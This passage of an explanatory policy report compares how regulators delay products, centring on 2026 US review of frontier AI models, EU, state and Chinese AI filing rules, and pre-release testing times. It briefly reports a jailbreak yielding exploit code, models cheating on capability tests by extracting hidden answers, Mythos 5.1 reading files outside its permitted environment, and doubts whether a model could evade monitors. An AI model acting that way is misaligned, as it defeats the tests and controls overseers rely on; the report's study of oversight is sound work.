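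The companies' influence over the FDA's review goals does not by itself amount to capture. The companies wanted faster reviews, but so did many patients, and the safety studies disagree about how much harm the deadlines did. A company pays its application fee before it knows the result, and the FDA can meet its goal by refusing the drug, so the fee pays for a timely decision rather than a favorable one. Pressure to approve would have to come from another source, such as managers who fear that unhappy companies will ask Congress not to renew the program.

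Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which an industry makes regulation weaker than the law intended. To show that fees have this effect, a researcher would need evidence that reviewers accept weaker proof as their dependence on fees grows, and that companies pushed for the change. Shorter review times are not enough, because they could also come from the extra staff that the fees pay for. If the fee laws themselves define the public interest, meeting their goals cannot be capture, but that conclusion will satisfy only people who trust how Congress wrote those laws.

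Reviewers may also be reluctant to upset a future employer. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad followed 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs at the FDA between 2001 and 2010. They reported in the *BMJ* in 2016 that 26 had left the agency and that 15 of those later worked or consulted for the drug industry.

This shows that reviewers often take jobs at drug companies, but not that they got those jobs by being lenient. Drug companies have good reason to hire specialists who can evaluate cancer trials, and a reviewer might even impress them by being strict. Carpenter and Moss discuss a telecommunications commissioner who joined a regulated company after a series of decisions that favored the industry. They conclude that capture was plausible in that case but not proved.

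Better evidence comes from patents. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Examiners extended much of this leniency to other prospective employers, and the effects were strongest in years when firms were hiring. The resulting patents were also of lower quality, measured by how often later patents cited them.

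The link to hiring years makes it harder to argue that examiners simply knew some firms' work better. It is less clear that the firms set out to influence anyone, as Carpenter and Moss's definition requires. The finding also does not apply directly to the FDA, where reviewers usually work in teams and a bad approval can harm patients. But it does show that the prospect of a job can affect reviewers' decisions, which counts of departing FDA staff cannot show.

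### Patients, the press and the agency itself

Patient groups, as well as companies, press for faster review. Carpenter's *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002) examined review times for 450 drugs between 1977 and 2000. The FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had received more news coverage, and when the richest organization representing its patients had a larger budget.

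In Carpenter's account, organized patients and reporters make delay more damaging for the agency. Someone who looked only at the companies might mistake the result for industry influence. Patient pressure and industry influence can overlap, since drug companies fund some patient groups. The pattern may also be unfair, because patients whose disease has a wealthy charity are not necessarily those who most need a new drug.

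The FDA also has its own reasons to wait, such as fear of blame, whether or not any company benefits. If the FDA does wait to deny petitions until a generic is ready, it protects itself from an early lawsuit, and the brand company gains only as a side effect. Before concluding that a company caused a delay, a researcher has to rule out that the delay suited the agency.

### Does procedure protect the weak?

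The law professor Nicholas Bagley argues in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) that procedure can worsen an agency's capture by the industry it regulates. Lawyers often defend hearings, comment periods and court review as safeguards against capture, because they force the agency to hear from others too. But using these procedures takes money and expertise, and companies and trade associations usually have more of both than the scattered public. Procedure also favors those who want no change, since an agency must complete every step before it can act, while an opponent may need to find a fault in only one.

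The law lets anyone petition the FDA, but companies with sales to protect filed nearly all the petitions against pending generics. Patients who would have saved money on a generic had little reason to follow the proceedings, and most would not have known that a petition existed.

A counterargument is that procedural rules may be a weak party's only way to be heard. The Hoopa Valley Tribe, for example, based its legal challenge to the Klamath settlement on the one-year limit on state certification. Without a procedural rule to enforce, the Tribe could not have made anyone respond to its complaints.

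Harvard Magazine's *Power, Petitions, and the People* (2021) describes how petitions helped build support for abolishing slavery from the 1830s through the 1850s, even while a gag rule restricted the subject in Congress. Petitions also played a significant part in winning women the vote, although only about 2 percent of petitions to Congress before then expressed women's views. These petitions worked by building a movement, and they did not hold up anyone's application while Congress considered them.

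Evidence supports both arguments, but they are partly about different powers. A right to be heard puts little burden on other people, while a power to stop a project until the agency has answered can do them a great deal of harm. The 2007 law on generic drugs tries to separate the two by requiring the FDA to answer a petition but normally barring it from holding up the generic in the meantime. This is workable because the agency can still withdraw a generic or change its label if the petitioner turns out to be right. A tribe that objects to a new dam would gain much less from a hearing held after construction, so weak parties have the best claim to a power of delay when the decision would be hard to reverse.

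## The United States review of frontier AI models in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of the most capable AI models. Within four weeks, before officials had finished designing that review, the government had forced one company to take two models offline and persuaded another company to hold back a third model. The public record consists mainly of the order, the companies' statements and the government's list of documents it will not release.

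| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs the order, which gives agencies 60 days to design the review |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 12 | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
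| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide, a day after the government lifts its controls |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| July 31 | Date on the finished framework for the voluntary review |
| September 1 | A nonprofit sues for the framework |
| October 30 | The government refuses to release any of it |

### What the order allows

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) required agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a framework through which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

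The 30-day limit applies only to the period before the release to trusted partners, not to the time between that release and the public one. If a developer gives the government access on March 1 and sends the model to a group of banks and utilities on March 31, it has used the full 30 days. The model could then stay with those partners until August without exceeding any limit in the order.

The order gives no reason for choosing 30 days. A May draft had allowed 90, and some in the industry wanted 14. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks and that major developers may decline to take part.

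Two clauses limit the order's legal force. Under one, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Under the other, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A company that thinks a review has lasted too long therefore can't sue to enforce the 30-day limit, though on paper it can release its model anyway.

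### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners who defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after the launch. The government used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

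The directive openly excluded foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The effect on American customers resembles a hidden veto, because they lost access through the difficulty of complying with the directive, although the government had not barred them.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit.

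If those tests were sound, the technique gave attackers little they could not already get. But the tests come from the company that wanted its product back, and the government has not published its technical case. An official might also have worried more about what else the same method could unlock than about the particular vulnerabilities.

Anthropic faced a late objection despite earlier government testing. In the weeks before the launch, the company had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups, which together spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because no developer can yet prevent all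 such jailbreaks.

The models returned in stages. Fortune (2026) reports that on June 26 the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but its letter mentioned no change for Fable 5. Department spokesman Benno Kass defended the pace, saying officials had worked diligently for "just two weeks" to protect security and keep the country's lead in AI.

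Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says it stops the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI found both extraordinarily strong.

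Anthropic also made four commitments:

- to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards
- to report serious jailbreaks quickly
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a shared industry standard

The company describes these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, not as conditions for lifting the controls. They may still have been among the conditions, but the published statements don't show whether they were.

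The new classifier is some evidence that the delay produced something useful, but weaker evidence that the shutdown was necessary. Anthropic might have trained the same classifier while Fable 5 stayed online, as it planned to do for jailbreaks found later. Whether the 19 days improved safety depends on how much harm the technique could have done in the meantime, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

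### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

The government issued no comparable directive to OpenAI. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities before launch and, at their request, was starting with a small group of partners, whose names it had given the government. It added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

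About 20 companies took part in the initial restricted release of GPT-5.6, all with the government's approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) cites a report that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

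The request may have been firmer than OpenAI's post suggests. Techopedia relays a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Altman to warn against a public release without prior approval. That account is second-hand, but the request came two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, so even without a call OpenAI had reason to think that refusing might have consequences.

During the preview, CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, OpenAI announced a general release for July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the release a green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

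A week earlier, Lutnick had said in a post about Anthropic that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Fable 5, unlike GPT-5.6, was under a binding control that only the government could lift. But anyone at OpenAI who read the post would have learned that the government sometimes approved models.

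The government may not have caused all of the 13-day gap between the preview and the general release. OpenAI also attributed the phased release to its own uncertainty about how people would use such a capable model, and it wanted to find out whether its safeguards would block legitimate work. But Altman wrote publicly that the company had planned to open the model to everyone on June 26, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government's request therefore changed the launch, even if OpenAI found a use for the extra time.

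### A framework of seven pages

The administration finished the framework around its August 1 deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on August 3 that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day. The official who confirmed this gave no details of the framework's contents.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on. Protect Democracy agrees that the government should test frontier models rigorously, but objects that a few officials can decide, without oversight, which products reach the market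 and which customers get them first.

By September 15, the government had handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On October 30, the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found (60 pages).

The government's list of those records is informative in itself. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes it:

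| Withheld records | Pages | The government's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, cybersecurity information, internal deliberation |
| A draft of the executive order, dated May 24, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which partners the government had cleared for early access, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, cybersecurity information, confidential customer lists |

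The messages begin the day before OpenAI's preview and continue for almost seven weeks after the framework was finished, so government clearance of early customers was more than an improvisation for GPT-5.6. The list does not name the models, so it can't show how many went through the process or whether any waited for an answer.

Officials say that releasing the documents could cause "grave damage to national security". This argument is stronger for some documents than for others. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and hackers with a list of early customers would know where to look for a powerful model. It is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing whether the 30 days can be extended. De Mooy points out that export rules for encryption have long included public thresholds, such as key length, while the government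 kept its assessment methods secret.

Secrecy also affects developers unequally. A large company that has read the seven-page framework can plan its launches around it, which gives it an advantage over newcomers that have to guess what the framework says. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the administration largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the framework, and that groups on the left and right have called for its publication.

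Protect Democracy understands the framework to cover only models whose developers keep their code private, which might explain why open-source developers were not involved. If that reading is correct, the framework has a large gap, because the case for checking a model before release is stronger when anyone can download it. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 the same day because customers used it through servers that the company and its cloud partners controlled, but once a developer publishes a model for download, nobody can recall the copies.

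### When do the 30 days begin?

The GPT-5.6 dates show why it matters when the review clock starts. By June 26, OpenAI had been previewing the model to officials for about a month. If the clock started with the first preview, the 30 days ended around when the model went to trusted partners, as the order envisages. The next 13 days fell in the partner stage, which has no time limit.

OpenAI says it previewed its plans and GPT-5.6's capabilities to the government, which could mean meetings and test results rather than access to the model. If the review clock starts only when officials can use the model, or when the NSA classes it as covered, the start date for GPT-5.6 is unknown. The public release came about six weeks after the first preview.

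Changes to a model raise the same problem as resubmitted applications in other kinds of review. Developers adjust their models and safeguards until the last moment, partly in response to what testers find. The order does not say whether an improved safeguard triggers another 30 days of access, or whether a minor new version counts as a new model. Reviewers could extend the review indefinitely if they were allowed to restart the clock after every improvement, while a developer allowed to substitute a different model on day 29 could avoid almost all of the review.

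The order doesn't provide for extending the 30 days or require officials to reach a decision by the end. A developer who has heard nothing by day 30 should therefore be able to proceed, since it never needed permission, but it still has to consider what the government could do under other laws. The unpublished framework may address this, but its rules might not bind officials tightly if companies cannot enforce them.

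The order also gives developers no way to appeal the NSA's classification of a model, the choice of partners, or a request to wait. A developer could still try to challenge a binding measure such as the June 12 directive under other laws, but a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the 19 days Anthropic spent negotiating. When the government issues no binding order, as with GPT-5.6, the company has no decision to contest.

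### Licensing in all but name

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events add up to a de facto licensing system. The government punished one developer with export controls, the next developer accepted limits on its launch, officials then cleared the wider release, and the rules remained secret. Adam Conner, who wrote the center's article, repeated the "de facto" description in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). In its lawsuit, Protect Democracy calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

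A simplified calculation shows how one open restriction could make a voluntary review hard to refuse. Suppose a developer can either wait 13 days, as OpenAI did, or launch at once and risk a 19-day withdrawal like Anthropic's. If only lost days count, waiting is better when the chance of a withdrawal is above 68 percent (13 divided by 19). But a withdrawal also breaks products that customers have built on the model. If that makes each day of withdrawal three times as harmful to the developer as a day of waiting, waiting is better when the chance is above 23 percent.

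After June 12, a cautious company could easily have put the risk that high, even if the government had threatened no one and the company didn't expect it to act against every model. So the White House official could be right that the law required no permission, but OpenAI still had good reason to behave as if it did.

A licensing system, however, normally applies to everyone, and the June events may have been an improvised response to unusually capable models. The administration had not warned of a general ban on unapproved releases, and its stated policy favored rapid deployment. Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* (2026) reports that officials wanted to find threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before the tools are widely used. That is an ordinary reason for a security review, and even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action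 against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

Critics also suspect retaliation, because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. OpenAI had no such dispute and still had to limit its launch, which is some evidence against retaliation. But Anthropic was treated much more harshly, so retaliation remains possible in its case.

On balance, "de facto licensing" describes June and early July better than "voluntary" does. The Anthropic case was an open restriction, made worse by an unexplained letter and the lack of any published process for lifting the restriction. The OpenAI case was one of friction, because a request changed the launch without anybody refusing it. It is much less certain whether either description still fits the period after August. It would help to know whether any developer has since released a covered model without the government's agreement,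 and what happened next.

### Delays since the summer

Companies have since delayed models for their own reasons. On September 28, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. On November 30, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model to strengthen protections against unauthorized hacking. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

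Six weeks is longer than the two summer interruptions combined, so government review is not always what delays a model. The summer delays could still be harmful, because a company that chooses to wait knows the reason and can warn its customers, while Anthropic could not warn its customers on June 12.

The government's influence also becomes harder to identify once developers expect a review. A company that has to give officials 30 days with a model can schedule its launch a month later and never announce an earlier date. It might also fix a weakness that officials found and describe the delay as its own decision. The Anthropic and OpenAI cases became public because one model was already on sale and the other model's developer said it had changed its plans.

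Two companies in one month are too few to estimate a typical delay, and both cases came before the framework existed. They also provide no comparison with similar models that the government left alone. CAISI's public assessments might have helped show what its reviewers found, but De Mooy notes that days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the office to stop issuing them.

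The 28 withheld messages could fill part of the gap because they record when the government cleared partners for particular models. Combined with the dates when officials first received each model and when the public first got it, they would show how long each stage lasted. The government could publish those dates without revealing test questions or customers' names.

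## AI filing duties and the time given to outside testers

Most AI laws let developers decide whether to release a model and require them only to file documents. If a company can launch as soon as it has filed, the requirement adds work but doesn't let anyone stall the launch. If an official has to accept the documents first, filing becomes an application for permission, and the official can delay the launch without refusing permission.

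| Rules | Main documents | When they are due | Can anyone else hold up the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk AI systems | Technical documentation and a declaration of conformity | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only where an outside body must certify the system |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | A report to the EU's AI Office | Normally by release | No, but the European Commission can restrict a model later |
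| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | By release, for the report | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework and incident reports | From January 2027 | No |
| China, public generative AI services | A security assessment with test questions and results | Before public launch | Yes |

### Europe's paperwork for AI systems and models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended for a sensitive purpose, such as hiring or border control, or is a safety component of a regulated product. Before selling such a system, the provider must write technical documentation that explains how it works, what data went into it, how the provider tested it and how people can oversee it. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the act's requirements.

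For most stand-alone systems, providers carry out this assessment themselves, sign a declaration and register the system in an EU database. No official has to read the file before launch, but authorities can demand it afterwards.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are an exception. Their providers can assess themselves only if they have followed official technical standards. Otherwise they need a certificate from an independent "notified body". Suppose a company has a face recognition system ready in January 2028, and the notified body has a nine-month queue. The company can start selling in January if it has followed a published standard, but if no standard has been published it must wait until October, even though nobody has found fault with the system.

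AI inside a regulated product follows that product's existing procedure. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, explains that manufacturers who could already assess a product themselves using standards do not have to hire an outside assessor just because they add high-risk AI.

Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had a separate set of duties, which include keeping technical documentation and giving it to the AI Office on request. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and can show this by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

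Companies that sign the code's safety chapter write a framework for managing these risks. The code requires them to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. For each model, they also send the AI Office a Model Report covering the risks they examined, the safeguards, and their reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The report is due by release, but a company acting in good faith can send an interim version then and the full one up to 15 business days later.

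A company does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve its report before launching a model. Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to fine companies and require them to restrict or withdraw a model, so launching on a weak report carries a legal risk. Companies do not have to publish the full reports, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether writing one ever changed a launch.

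### Why the European dates moved

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The deadline for stand-alone systems moved back 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the deadline for systems inside regulated products moved back 12 months, to August 2, 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amendments also simplify documentation for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

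The official reasons for the delay were missing standards and slow preparation by national governments. The standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, according to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*. When the European Commission proposed the delay that November, it also said countries had been late to choose the authorities and assessment bodies that the act relies on. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the new dates give the standards committee time to publish.

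Just Security's example of the problem is software that screens benefit claims for fraud, for which no standard sets an acceptable rate of false accusations. Suppose an agency screens 100,000 claims, of which 99,000 are honest. A system that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest claims accuses 990 people, and one that flags 5 percent accuses 4,950. With no standard, the provider of either system could document its error rate, call it acceptable and certify the system. If victims later sued, the court might have little except the provider's own document to judge the system by.

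Critics saw the delay as a favor to industry. Verdict (2025) called it closer to regulatory capture than housekeeping, and cited campaign groups' estimate that large technology companies had spent more than €151 million on lobbying in Brussels that year. The spending shows motive and effort, but the standards were already late when the Commission proposed the delay. Just Security points out that industry representatives sit on the standards groups and have reasons to keep the requirements loose. Proof that they slowed the work would make the charge of capture much stronger.

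Established companies gain from the delay. Most high-risk systems already on sale when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their providers significantly change the design. A company that launches in November 2027 can therefore avoid duties that a rival launching in January 2028 must meet.

The Commission had originally proposed applying the rules once standards were ready, with fixed dates as a backstop. The final law keeps only the fixed dates. If the standards are late again and legislators don't postpone the rules a second time, the rules will take effect anyway, and biometric companies may need certificates from outside bodies that are only just starting work.

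### Publication laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It grew out of a working group's advice, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, summed up as "trust but verify". Companies should publish information about their models and safety practices, and outsiders should be able to check it. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

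- publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and publish any important change within 30 days
- publish a report on each new or substantially changed frontier model by the time they release it, including a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months
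- report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

No state official checks these documents before a launch, so the law has no review clock for officials to pause. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. That gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. METR found in December 2025 that 9 of 12 published company policies set conditions for halting a release. But a company can rewrite its framework before releasing a model, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

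Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that favors free markets, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Both offer judgements about how strict the law should be, without measurements of its effect on releases.

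The first year has produced little evidence on that effect. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state's first public summary of incident reports is not due until 2027. California has also adopted laws that the governor's office calls the first US standards for independent AI audits (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

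New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though developers would have made the first judgement of that risk themselves. The final law dropped the ban. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law that is also built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI.

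### China's filing numbers

In China, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public must complete a filing if the service could influence public opinion, a category that covers most chatbots. The duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Models that a company uses only internally are exempt.

The company first assesses its own service. It then sends the results, its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labeling training data to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials review the file and can test the model themselves. If the provincial office is satisfied, it sends the file to the national regulator, which reviews it again and publishes the names of services that pass. A company whose app only uses someone else's approved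 model can register locally through a simpler process.

Technical requirements issued in February 2024 list 31 risks, from political content that the state forbids to discrimination and violations of privacy. They set these minimum tests:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 98 percent acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90 percent acceptable |
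| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5 percent refused |

A company cannot pass the last two tests with a model that refuses everything, because it would pass the first of them and fail the second. Published thresholds also give applicants a clearer target than European companies have while they wait for standards. But officials can ask their own questions, and a company may not know why they disliked an answer.

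The regulator had listed 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. It publishes no matching count of applications, refusals or withdrawals, so the 346 might represent nearly all the applications or a small minority of them.

Evidence on waiting times is mostly anecdotal. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in July 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that passing took months of guesswork and adjustment. Chinese law firms and filing agents also commonly quote several months, but they sell help with the process. The dates for Baidu's Ernie chatbot are firmer. Baidu presented it in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on August 31, over five months later, but that gap isn't a clean measure of review time because the rules took effect only in mid-August.

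Apple may have faced something closer to a hidden veto. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that an application by Apple and its partner Alibaba to offer AI features on iPhones in China had stalled at the regulator because of trade tensions with the United States. If that account is right, the companies had no refusal to contest, and the delay had nothing to do with the model's test results.

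### How long outside testers get

Independent testers in the United States and Britain usually have no power to stop a release. The developer sets the launch date, so any delay in giving testers access shortens the test instead of postponing the release.

The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, about as long as the 30-day limit in the US executive order. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers often get much less time. The periods below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled from public documents with an AI model and then spot-checked.

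| Model and release date | Tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
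| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 8 days |

METR's test of GPT-5 came closest to the European figure. METR received a first version on July 10, 2025, 20 working days before release, and shared preliminary results on August 1. The table covers only tests of disclosed length, so it can't show what is typical or prove that access is getting shorter.

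Even these periods overstate the time testers had with the right version of the model. METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It got an early version on November 4 and another on November 7, and learned on November 11 that the second was final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally run its tests again. A regulator in that position could have restarted its review clock, but METR had two days before it sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14.

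According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses using existing tools, but lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But longer access takes up the developer's staff and can delay a release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the results apply to a version nobody will use.

### What the testers left undone

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. Apollo decided that developing the necessary experiments would take too long and gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one.

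OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar gap in testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute examined whether people could monitor the model by reading its reasoning, but did not finish testing the model as an agent carrying out tasks over many steps. It was therefore less sure whether the model could get past monitors in practice, and it said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

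More testing time would not have fixed every problem. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts, with length defined as the time a human expert needs. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden answers. The estimate was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. It needed harder tasks that were more difficult to cheat on, and a tester has to build those before the model arrives.

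The scope of METR's review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also left some gaps. The review did not cover misuse or biological weapons, and METR relied on OpenAI's assurances about training without verifying them. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

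A developer may give an outside tester no access before launch. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, without first giving the UK institute access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The company had not left the institute out before, and US organizations did get access. British officials worried about growing protectionism, and Anthropic had not explained its decision.

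Testing after release can only partly replace testing before it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate the public version of Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards blocked some test questions or sent them to a weaker model.

### Safety reports after the launch

Developers have sometimes published their own safety reports weeks after releasing a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published its model card, a short summary of the model and its safety tests, 22 days later. Google described the first release as experimental. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 that year and dated its model card August 20, six weeks later. Neither SB 53 nor the Code of Practice applied yet, so the companies faced no legal penalty for the delays.

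A report published on launch day can still change. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card with the model on September 3, 2026, and revised it several times that month. One revision corrected health test results that a misconfiguration had distorted, and another added limitations to the alignment section. These corrections made the card more accurate, but people who read it on the first day to decide whether to use the model saw the earlier version.

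### Did the documents change any release?

Outside tests have changed products. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response but launched the model before the institute could verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The newsletter argues that developers should not have the final say.

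eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic has also changed its defenses in response to outside findings. In other cases Anthropic only documented the problem. It disclosed that during an external test, Mythos 5.1 had exploited a weakness to read files outside its permitted environment. The company rated the incident low in severity and released the model.

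A company's own framework can have more effect than a report written for outsiders. When OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, its framework required safeguards even for internal use, and the company paused internal work that did not comply. The model's card does not give an original launch date, so outsiders cannot tell whether this delayed the public release.

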